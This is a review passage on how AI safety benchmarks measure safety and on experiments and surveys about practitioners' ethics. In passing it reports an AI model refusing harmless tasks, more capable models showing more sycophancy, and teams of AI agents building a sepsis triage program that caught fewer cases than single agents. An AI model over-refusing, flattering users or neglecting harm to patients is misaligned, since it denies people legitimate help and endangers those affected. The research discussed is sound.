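An average safety score counts a rude reply and instructions for suicide as equal failures unless the scoring rule distinguishes them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% measured safety only by pass and fail rates, ignoring severity. It recommends borrowing from safety engineering, where risk is severity multiplied by likelihood.

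Repeating a test gives a better idea of how dependable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every task six times. From these tries, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

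Small differences between models grew when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on this stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%). This was partly because Opus refused 1.6% of the time, although the tasks were harmless.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did much better because most of its errors were on a few tasks that it got wrong every time. A developer can find such an error by trying the right prompt once. But across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, and a single try can easily miss those errors.

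The exam measures reliability on easy tasks, not safety. Its scores do not predict error rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original tasks correctly, but they tried each one only once and never saw the variants, so no one knows how people would do on the stricter measure. The method would still suit safety tests well, because a chatbot that refuses to help with a poisoning on the first request might agree on the fifth, or when the user rewords it.

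### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark can also measure something different from what its name suggests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into a single measure of general ability. They then checked how strongly safety benchmark scores correlated with that measure across a couple of dozen chat models. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.

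A developer could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. But several tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) correlated only weakly with ability. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers, with a correlation of −0.67 between ability and score.

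A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with models' general capabilities. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit whatever the cause. But the correlation undermines the claim that a higher score is evidence of the developer's work on safety. The models in the study are also old now, and such correlations can change as researchers add newer models.

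Later work found that safety benchmarks are also inconsistent with one another. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight benchmarks and up to 192 models with statistical methods used for human exams. Three traits accounted for 77% of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise a model's score on one benchmark by making the model less helpful on another.

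Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using models from 2024 and 2025. In one of these benchmarks, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings would be right. It would score 0.69 on F1, the benchmark's main score, which is the harmonic mean of these two rates. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

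Three of the agent benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it labelled only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm's score does not separate refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model may look safe partly because it cannot complete the task. In that case, its score would get worse as it became more capable, even if it refused just as often.

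Benchmarks are useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for detecting when a new version is worse. They can also be cheap to run. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen prompts could stand in for several of the full benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the cost. This method estimates the average score efficiently, but because it favours prompts that separate the models and drops those that every model passes, it is even less likely than the full benchmark to catch a rare failure.

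A deployer could spend the savings on its own tests. A pharmacy planning a chatbot, for example, might collect the questions its customers ask about doses, including harmless ones that a cautious model may refuse. Pharmacists could grade each wrong answer by the injury it might cause, and the pharmacy could ask the dangerous questions hundreds of times in different words. After the launch, it would still need to review a sample of conversations, give customers a way to report bad answers, and give someone on duty the authority to switch the chatbot off.

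## Experiments on what changes practitioners' decisions

A pharmacist with the authority to switch off a chatbot may still leave it running, and a developer with a good fairness measure may never compute it. To find out what makes practitioners act, researchers can randomly assign them to work with or without some form of help, such as a code of ethics, a warning or better data. Random assignment tends to even out other differences between the groups, such as how much people already cared about ethics, so if the groups make clearly different decisions, the help is the likely cause.

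### Showing developers a code of ethics

Mittelstadt and other critics of principles cite an experiment on the ACM's code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half of them read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. All participants then read 11 scenarios, most adapted from questions on an online forum for developers, and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

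Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' decisions in any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that recognised an official test and cut pollution only during the test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 (43%) were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not (38%).

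The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a useful effect. The professionals' answers to that scenario are compatible with the code lowering the share willing to write the software by 13 percentage points or raising it by 24. The largest gap among professionals was in a scenario about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code and 50% of the others chose the same action. But with 11 scenarios, chance alone would produce a gap that large in at least one of them about a quarter of the time.

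The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured the effect of the ACM's text beyond that of a vague statement of values. It did not test either one against no statement at all.

The ACM intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions, and having participants read it once is a reasonable way to test whether the text alone changes a developer's judgement. But this reveals little about what a code can do in an organisation, where employees can cite it when refusing a manager's order, trainers can use it to work through difficult cases, and the company can dismiss people who break it. The participants had no manager to refuse and only reported what they would do.

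Other writers have drawn broader conclusions. Corrêa and colleagues, comparing AI ethics with bioethics, use the experiment to argue that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. Hagendorff asked whether AI guidelines affect decisions and answered, "No, most often not." But McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies, mostly from other fields, that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect. Their own result adds to the evidence that publishing a code is not enough, but it provides little evidence about codes that organisations enforce.

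Knowledge of a real scandal was more closely related to the students' answers. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen affair was willing to write the test-evading software, but 12 of the other 44 were (p = 0.013). The researchers did not choose who knew about the scandal, so the students who follow the news may already have been more cautious.

### Better data, reminders and guidance

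*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined what engineers built rather than what they said they would do. About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of information in a job application. Most were taking a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers then ran the programs on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew, and on pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

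Each engineer worked under one of four randomly assigned conditions:

- Biased data, from a sample that overrepresented people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths and so gave a misleading picture of women.
- Representative data.
- The biased data, with a reminder that it might be biased.
- The biased data, with the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

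Cowgill and Dell'Acqua also planned to vary the rewards. According to the trial's public registration, *Biased Programmers?* (2019), students would face either a higher or a lower accuracy threshold for passing the assignment, and would receive more or less extra credit for the same improvement.

Biased data caused most of the biased predictions, and representative data reduced them. About a third of the benefit came from the engineers' effort, because those with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues give no figure in their summary for how far the bias fell.

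The reminder made programs more accurate mainly by making their errors less erratic, not by reducing bias. Suppose four women would each score 250 on the test. One program predicts 190, 270, 210 and 250, and another predicts 230 for all of them. The second program's average error is smaller (20 points instead of 30), but both programs underestimate the women by 20 points on average. An employer that checked only accuracy would see an improvement, although the women as a group would be no better off.

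Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the programs in this condition were worse overall than those from engineers who had only the reminder. Those who understood the guidance may also have been better programmers to begin with. The engineers in 2019 mostly had to apply the method themselves. An engineer today could ask a coding agent to do it, which might solve the problem of advice being too much work to follow, but the engineer would still have to ask.

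Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. However, programs by different men tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions from a man's program and a woman's was more accurate than averaging predictions from two men's. This supports having men and women work together, but not relying on female engineers to ensure fairness.

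The rewards in this experiment also differed from those in many companies. The researchers judged every program on a representative population, so an engineer who corrected the bias could score higher. If an employer judged programs against the ratings of managers who underrated women, a fairer program would look less accurate, and a larger bonus for accuracy could make the bias worse.

### Reading an explanation

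A practitioner may also have the right information but misread it. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two tools, SHAP and InterpretML. InterpretML draws charts of a model simple enough to read directly.

The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The exercise contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong. One of the others saw the spike at 38 and decided that it "makes sense". Only one person noticed that three job categories were different names for the same thing.

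On average, the data scientists identified 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, each of whom saw charts from one of the two tools. For about half, the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. People who saw these false explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, model or tool, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across all the groups, roughly two thirds considered it ready.

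People read the simple model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and with less mental effort. This is some reason to prefer simple models, but the two tools explained different models, and five of the six authors worked at Microsoft, which develops InterpretML. The experiment also had no group without explanations, unlike Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' test with fraud analysts, so it cannot show whether people did better or worse with the tools than they would have without them.

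### Stories of harm and a compulsory method

A practitioner who thinks ethics is irrelevant to a project is unlikely to open a toolkit. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tried to interest such people with short, surprising stories, written by a language model, about how their own systems could hurt someone. In one story, a maintenance program keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down and traps the only disabled employee inside for hours.

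Nahar and colleagues advertised their experiment as a study of how to evaluate machine learning, because people with little interest in ethics seldom volunteer for ethics research. The 29 participants each looked for possible harms from one of their own projects, using two fairness sections of Microsoft's impact assessment. They completed one section without stories and the other with either two surprising stories or two ordinary ones of similar length.

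People who read the surprising stories spent ten times longer looking for harms than those who read ordinary ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm. The ratios may be this large partly because the people who read ordinary stories added so little.

More categories do not necessarily lead to better decisions. A team that worries about a man trapped in a lift might neglect a duller fault that affects thousands of people. In a larger set of stories, the same language model rated 89% of the surprising ones as relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones, because some of the surprising stories were too dramatic. Nahar and colleagues surveyed participants two months later to ask whether they had changed anything, but acknowledge that such a survey cannot establish lasting effects.

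An organisation can also require people to consider ethics. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied five teams of Finnish students who had to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics, while designing a futuristic product over ten weeks. Users of the method work through an ethical problem and justify their decision. The researchers interviewed the students after the course and found that the requirement had made them think more about their own responsibility. One team worried that people might misuse its vehicle, so it added biometric registration so that only the owner could drive it.

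The students disliked the method. One team called it "a burden" and remembered it only after designing something. The same team learned more from its own discussions, then fitted them into the nine steps to meet the course requirements. The teams left a record of their decisions and reasons, which would help anyone who later wanted to question them. But they had not worked out who would be responsible for any harm. Some said the user was responsible, while others pointed out that the product was only a prototype.

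Vakkuri and Kemell concluded that the effect would disappear once teams were no longer required to use the method. All the teams in their study used RESOLVEDD, so, as they acknowledge, it cannot show whether the nine steps caused the effect or any compulsory discussion would have done the same. The study is also too small to estimate the size of the effect.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

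When everyone assumes that somebody else will deal with a problem, an obvious remedy is to make a particular person responsible for it. The most detailed recent test of this idea used AI agents instead of people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so treating just 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445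 ((27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100). The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The difference was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points with two other models, and only 1 and 5 points with the remaining two. The researchers repeated most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. The table below gives their estimates across the models. The last column shows how much of each gain came from agents testing the whole program, noticing harm to patients and trying to fix it.

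| Change to the ordinary team | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Part of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead | 24.1 | 84% |
| A group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| A safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| A safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| A safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Coders in ordinary teams tended to stay within their own parts of the program, so often none of them tested the finished program on patient records. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly changed this. It seems to have made each coder more cautious within its own part.

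Mutual critique did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to refer concerns to the manager. A principle that makes everyone responsible for safety may therefore have little effect on a team of agents unless one of them also has the job of checking the result.

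The safety lead was less dependable in other tests. Its results were uneven for two of the five models on the sepsis task and inconsistent when teams built a news recommender. Combining the lead with the document worked better on the recommender task, though one model's teams remained 8 points less safe than its single agents. Catching more sepsis cases improved safety but usually meant treating more patients and spending more. The estimates in the last column depend on how another language model interpreted the agents' transcripts. That model had to quote evidence, but it had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgement.

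All five models came from Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. Deployers using teams of Claude agents can apply the findings fairly directly, but managers of human engineers should apply them more cautiously.

People do spread responsibility in groups. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like a seizure. Before it ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear it sought help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The experiment doesn't show that appointing a safety lead would solve the problem among people. An agent given that role treats it as an instruction and can edit any file immediately. A human lead may need a manager's permission to delay a launch, and may lose a promotion by asking for it. Colleagues might also check less themselves because safety is now someone else's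 job. But telling every employee that they are personally responsible might work better than it did with agents, because people can lose their jobs or face a lawsuit.

### Comparing information, incentives and responsibility

Information had more effect when it was about the practitioner's own work. A general code produced no detectable change, while stories about people's own projects led them to look much harder for harms. In one experiment, though, most engineers did not follow technical guidance that addressed exactly the problem they had. Better data helped most, and it required no new skill from them. If a company wants less biased programs and can pay for only one remedy, representative data would therefore be a better choice than another guide for its engineers.

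There is less evidence on incentives, because only Cowgill and colleagues varied rewards. The rewards had more effect on engineers who also had good data. Responsibility would plausibly also have more effect on people with the means to act on it, since a safety lead without test data or the power to change the program could do little about a problem. But this is a guess, because none of these experiments varied how much authority human practitioners had.

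The interventions can't be ranked by size of effect because the researchers measured different things, including stated choices, errors in predicted test scores, minutes spent and sepsis cases caught. None of them followed a system into use and counted the people it harmed. Most of the tasks were short, and a wrong answer had little or no consequence for anyone, although the bootcamp students did receive real grades. McNamara and colleagues adapted an earlier study of business students, which had also found no significant effect from a code of ethics, but most of the other findings here rest on one experiment each.

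Practitioners also depend on one another, which tests of individuals don't capture. *AI LEGO* (2025), which compares a harm-finding tool with Google Docs, is more realistic because a developer drafts a plan for an AI system, and a product manager and a designer then look for harms that could result. A company could go further by giving some randomly chosen teams a safety lead several months before the others. It could then compare how many serious faults each group fixed before launch, how often a lead's objection delayed a product, and how many complaints affected people made afterwards.

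## Interviews and surveys on what stops practitioners

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed practitioners to learn why they do or don't act on AI principles. Practitioners have managers to persuade, launch dates to meet and colleagues who disagree with them, pressures that are absent from most experiments.

Most participants in these interviews and surveys volunteer, so people who care about ethics are probably overrepresented. They also describe their own conduct, which they may remember as better than it was. Few participants are executives who set budgets and deadlines, so when an engineer says management blocked a fix, the researchers have seldom heard management's account.

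### Time, authority and reward

Companies neglected their ethics codes long before AI. Ruster cites a 1999 study of America's 1,000 largest firms. It found that most had adopted ethics policies and codes, the cheapest measures available, but that firms differed widely in how far they acted on them.

Rakova and colleagues (2021) found similar problems when they interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. In Ruster's summary, employees often volunteered for ethics work without recognition because their companies rewarded other things. Companies measured this work misleadingly or not at all, and tended to act only after bad publicity. Some tried to reward ethics work but made the incentives so rigid that they demotivated employees.

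Even employees with "ethics" in their job titles may lack authority. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They could rarely order a change, so they had to persuade product teams. Companies prioritised product launches, ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers relied on. Raising a problem was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

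In *It's about Power* (2023), Widder and colleagues found that software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist or a set of principles, but had more difficulty resolving them. Training these engineers to recognise ethical problems would therefore have done little to help. They could propose a technical fix, make a business case, refuse the work or organise with colleagues, but many did nothing because they needed the income, feared a blacklist or depended on their employer for a visa. Strict hierarchies discouraged people from speaking up, as did some friendly workplaces. Some engineers found it easier to raise concerns when they worked remotely, because they had fewer social ties to their colleagues.

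### Responsibility for components

Developers usually assemble an AI system from models, datasets and software libraries that other people made. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they tended to think dealing with it was somebody else's job.

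Suppose one firm supplies a language model, a second builds a CV-scoring feature on it, a third sells the finished screening program, and an employer chooses the cut-off score. The program rejects blind applicants because it cannot read their files. The supplier could say it never meant the model for hiring, the second firm that it tested only the files it received, the seller that it did not write the scoring feature, and the employer that it cannot inspect any of it. Even if all of this were true, the applicants would have nobody to question.

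Ruster connects this attitude to a belief that technology is neutral, so that someone who makes a pipe is not responsible if another person turns it into a gun. This is partly true, because the maker of a general component cannot foresee every use, but the maker knows things that later users don't, such as which kinds of file they tested. Widder and Nafus therefore propose that engineers pass on what they know about a component's flaws and limits, which is more realistic than asking each engineer to answer for the whole system. Publishing the code helps outsiders find faults, but it does little about harmful uses of software that works as intended, and may make them easier.

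Managers do not agree on who is responsible either. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries during August and September 2024. Two thirds came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest came from online forums. The invitation did not mention ethics, which should have reduced the usual bias towards people who care about the subject. Of the 414, 307 had experience developing AI.

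The survey asked 61 managers who was mainly responsible for making sure their company followed AI principles, and allowed more than one answer. The development team and upper management each got 64%, and the legal team and the ethics committee each got 43%. One manager wrote that the company built what clients asked for and "cannot control the end usage".

### Committed people who see different harms

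*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) tested whether people whose work has a moral purpose agree on what responsible AI requires, as they should if commercial pressure were the whole problem. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems to fight human trafficking, in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. All wanted to stop exploitation, but they recognised different harms.

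One interviewee's organisation developed a chatbot for possible victims of abuse. The designers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. The interviewee saw traceable information as a danger to the victim.

An investigator who gathers intelligence from the dark web saw the same kind of information as a way to find victims. The investigator said that where people are being exploited, "they have no right to privacy". This person checked data for bias and audited its sources to make the intelligence reliable, not to decide whether anyone should collect it.

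Another investigator searched for suspicious patterns in visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records. Do-Ngoc and Carmel asked whether such indicators could lead to profiling by nationality or race. The investigator replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that investigators' professional habits gave this person no ready way to discuss the problem. The investigator may also have understood the question and preferred not to answer.

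Harm to workers mattered most to companies when it threatened the business. An interviewee who worked on software that rates suppliers' risks said most companies did not care about forced labour until investors pressed them. An adviser to civil society groups pointed out that a company can lower its own risk by avoiding a supplier, but this does not help the supplier's workers.

Profession did not determine everyone's views. One interviewee who built tools for police and border agencies was also an academic, and thought that identifying individuals was much riskier than looking for patterns. This person accepted that the police would lose some investigative power as a result, and also objected to vulnerability ratings that prioritise women and children, because under them a man could never count as highly vulnerable. Fourteen interviews are too few to tell whether a profession shapes people's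 values or attracts people who already hold them.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel distinguish four points at which a concern can disappear, each of which needs a different remedy.

| What happens to the concern | Example from the interviews | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | An investigator had little to say about racial profiling | Involve other professions and affected people when defining the problem |
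| Something else outweighs it | An investigator put finding victims above privacy | Record the trade-off, who made it and why |
| The person cannot act, or leaves it to others | A developer said that ethics was up to whoever applied the technology | Provide time and authority, and settle who is responsible |
| The finished tool reflects only part of it, or nobody uses the tool | Few people adopted a model that gave more weight to protecting victims | Track what became of each concern and fund maintenance |

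Training might have helped the investigator who had little to say about profiling, but it would not have helped a researcher developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea. That researcher already knew that the tool required long contact with the people who would use it or be affected by it. The fellowship funding the work provided no resources or connections for this, the prototype remained unfinished, and the researcher lost motivation.

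Some responsible decisions are hard to see from outside. A team building a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team rejected it as too dangerous for the workers. An auditor examining the finished tool would see no evidence of this decision, so Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend recording what developers chose not to collect. The researchers did not interview any survivors or workers, who might have disagreed with the team.

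### Differences by role and region

In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 68% of practitioners with development experience said they "always" or "often" considered AI principles in their work, and 12% said they rarely or never did. The share who occasionally considered at least some of the principles differed by role.

| Role | People with development experience | Consider AI principles at least occasionally |
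|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance and maintenance | 20 | 92% |
| Security and privacy | 13 | 92% |
| Management | 62 | 92% |
| Research and ethics | 25 | 90% |
| Development and data science | 142 | 85% |
| Requirements analysis (working out what a system must do) | 39 | 75% |

The low figure for requirements analysts is a concern because they influence a system before anyone builds it. Nearly a quarter of them rarely or never included ethics in their requirements documents. About 30% thought ethical requirements hindered a project, while 59% thought they improved it.

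These figures probably overstate what people do. When asked whether their company assessed a product's ethical risks and effects, 64.5% of the 107 developers who answered said yes. But some of the assessments they described were security checks before release or reviews by colleagues. A researcher who had to write ethics statements for academic papers admitted, "Honestly I lie", and used the same two sentences each time to say that the work posed no risk.

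Practitioners in different roles were similarly familiar with AI principles but differed more in how often they considered them. Role accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in familiarity, compared with 15.5% of the variation in how often people considered the principles. Practitioners who were more familiar with laws and official frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act, also considered ethics more often, while years of experience made no clear difference. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that companies should teach these frameworks. That may help, but the link could also arise because practitioners who already care about ethics read about the law, or because people who rate themselves highly on one question tend to do so on the next.

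People in different roles differed more in their methods. Two thirds of quality assurance staff looked for bias by testing results for vulnerable groups, but this was among the methods developers chose least. Only 15 quality assurance staff answered this question. If the pattern holds more widely, many teams will discover discrimination only after they have built the system.

Regional differences are less certain. Two thirds of the requirements analysts in North America and 89% in Europe prioritized privacy. Elsewhere the most common choice was democracy and the rule of law, at 62.5%. But only 34 analysts answered, so a few more replies could change these percentages. Among managers, North Americans were the most likely to report an ethics committee (57%), Europeans to report guidelines for developing AI (64%), and people from other regions to report regular audits (87%). Europeans rated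 themselves least familiar with every principle except privacy, although the EU had just passed the AI Act. They may have a stricter standard for familiarity, and the regional difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Privacy as security and compliance

Developers knew privacy best of all the principles and considered it most often. But when Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on AI products in industry for *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good. I Don't Know If We're Doing Bad* (2024), few knew about the privacy risks that AI itself creates or worsens. For privacy, they mainly complied with laws and company policies, and they had little reason to do more than the minimum. The developer of a photo app, for example, might get consent and encrypt every picture without considering that a model could guess a user's health or sexuality from the pictures.

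When Baldwin and colleagues surveyed security and privacy specialists about how their companies dealt with AI's security and privacy risks, 92% mentioned access controls and 58% encryption. These keep outsiders away from the data but do not limit what the company's own model infers. Only a third mentioned privacy-enhancing technology, which includes differential privacy, and a third mentioned working with AI developers to identify risks. About a dozen people answered, so these percentages are rough, but the pattern fits what Lee and colleagues heard.

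Some organisations lack basic security. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees described charities that emailed unprotected spreadsheets of sensitive information because they did not know how to secure them, and worried that staff would paste survivors' details into ChatGPT. A researcher at an international organisation had much better protection, using synthetic data and differential privacy to let others study trafficking without identifying victims. The researcher accepted that someone might defeat this protection in future, but had put off dealing with that risk.

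### Checklists and toolkits in use

A checklist can fail because its users had no part in writing it. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that aircraft manufacturers often wrote pilots' checklists and that airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, or ran several items together, and so missed critical actions.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) describe this history in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, and they tried to avoid repeating it. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. While conducting 14 initial interviews, they drafted a fairness checklist based on existing checklists and earlier research. It covered six stages of a system's life, from the first idea to later updates. Practitioners then criticised the draft in workshops.

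Participants described fairness work as improvised and dependent on a few passionate individuals. They thought a checklist could turn these efforts into a regular process and give those individuals something to point to when colleagues objected. But they expected this to work only if the checklist fitted their team's existing routines and the organisation supported it. These are expectations, and a checklist that practitioners helped to design could still fail to make systems fairer.

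Madaio and colleagues also criticise the yes-or-no questions on many AI checklists, which can make a complex decision look like simple compliance. They prefer the approach of structural engineers, who use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks. A team working on a screening program could easily tick "yes" beside "Have you tested for fairness?" It would learn more from an item that required the engineer who calculated the impact ratio to meet the recruiter who chose the cut-off score.

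Fairness toolkits similarly tempt developers to consider only what the toolkits measure. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to develop a machine learning model and describe their process. They found that toolkits can introduce developers to measures they would not otherwise have used, but developers may then stop once they get a good score and overlook harms that do not appear in the model's outputs.

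Fairness toolkits can measure little in some products. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein et al., 2019), people who worked on chatbots and search engines said they could not express fairness as a difference in performance between groups. Deng and colleagues watched practitioners try to use fairness toolkits and found that the practitioners needed more help applying the tools to their own products and discussing the results with colleagues in other jobs.

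### Duties that engineers value, and duties that they resent

A binding law gives employees a reason to act that AI principles lack, but employees may still do as little as possible. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studies this problem at a start-up that makes AI software for training and guiding industrial workers, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. In November 2025, eight of the company's engineers and product staff spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements that Jarvers had drawn from the EU's AI Act. The company's products did not count as high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones did.

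Staff welcomed a requirement to log what an AI system does because they already wanted better records for investigating customers' complaints. Two developers installed a logging tool in 32 hours of work. They hit a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer's deadline was close. Another requirement was to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The company's chatbot already did this, so the product needed no change, and the company spent about two hours recording that it complied.

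Technical documentation was less popular. The governance officer and three developers spent about eight hours drawing diagrams of the system, and the developers judged the benefit beyond compliance "negligible". They also thought formal risk management took a lot of effort for little effect. The law provided for a simplified documentation template for small companies, but the European Commission had not published one 20 months after the law's enactment. A start-up that wrote full documentation in the meantime might have to redo it.

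Overall, staff valued the duties that helped users or themselves and saw little point in those that mainly served auditors and regulators. This is understandable but bad for accountability, because auditors and regulators are the people entitled to question the company, and they cannot do so without records. Even the popular logging tool identified only the customer organisation that used the system and not the person who checked the result, although the Act requires that person to be identified for certain high-risk systems. This detail would do little to help an engineer find a fault, but it could matter a great deal to someone harmed by a careless check.

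The workshop changed how some participants talked about governance. One wrote that it now seemed "less like a necessary evil". Yet seven of the eight still agreed afterwards that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. Staff put their names on the questionnaires and a colleague led the session, so they had reason to soften any criticism. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the results for only eight weeks, and doubt that a single workshop can have a lasting effect.

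### Whom companies consult, and about what

Developers often consult people outside their team, but mainly to improve the product. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared this practice with 56 guidance documents from 29 governments, international bodies and other non-commercial organisations. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended consultation as a way to give affected people more power over decisions. Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a specific system they had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

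The most common reason for consulting people was to understand their needs, which 58% of the practitioners chose, while 48% chose making the system easier to use and 41% chose matching customers' expectations. Only 11% wanted to give affected people a say.

Practitioners' choice of whom to consult followed the same pattern. Of the 130 practitioners, 58% involved typical users. Although 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% involved such people. Similarly, 28% said it affected the general public, but only 4% involved the public. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to consult that group. This comparison is weak for the public because only about five practitioners had involved them.

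Practitioners mostly sought outside opinions by testing prototypes or checking that people could use the system. Its purpose was already fixed by then, which limited what anyone could change. None of the ten interviewees had chosen a system's purpose together with its users or other affected people. An employer working this way might ask job applicants whether the buttons on its form were clear, but not whether a program should judge them.

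This limited consultation is still useful because it can, for example, help make forms work with screen readers. But companies can comply with guidance that merely tells them to "involve stakeholders" by testing only whether their interface is usable. They may also ignore what they learn. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

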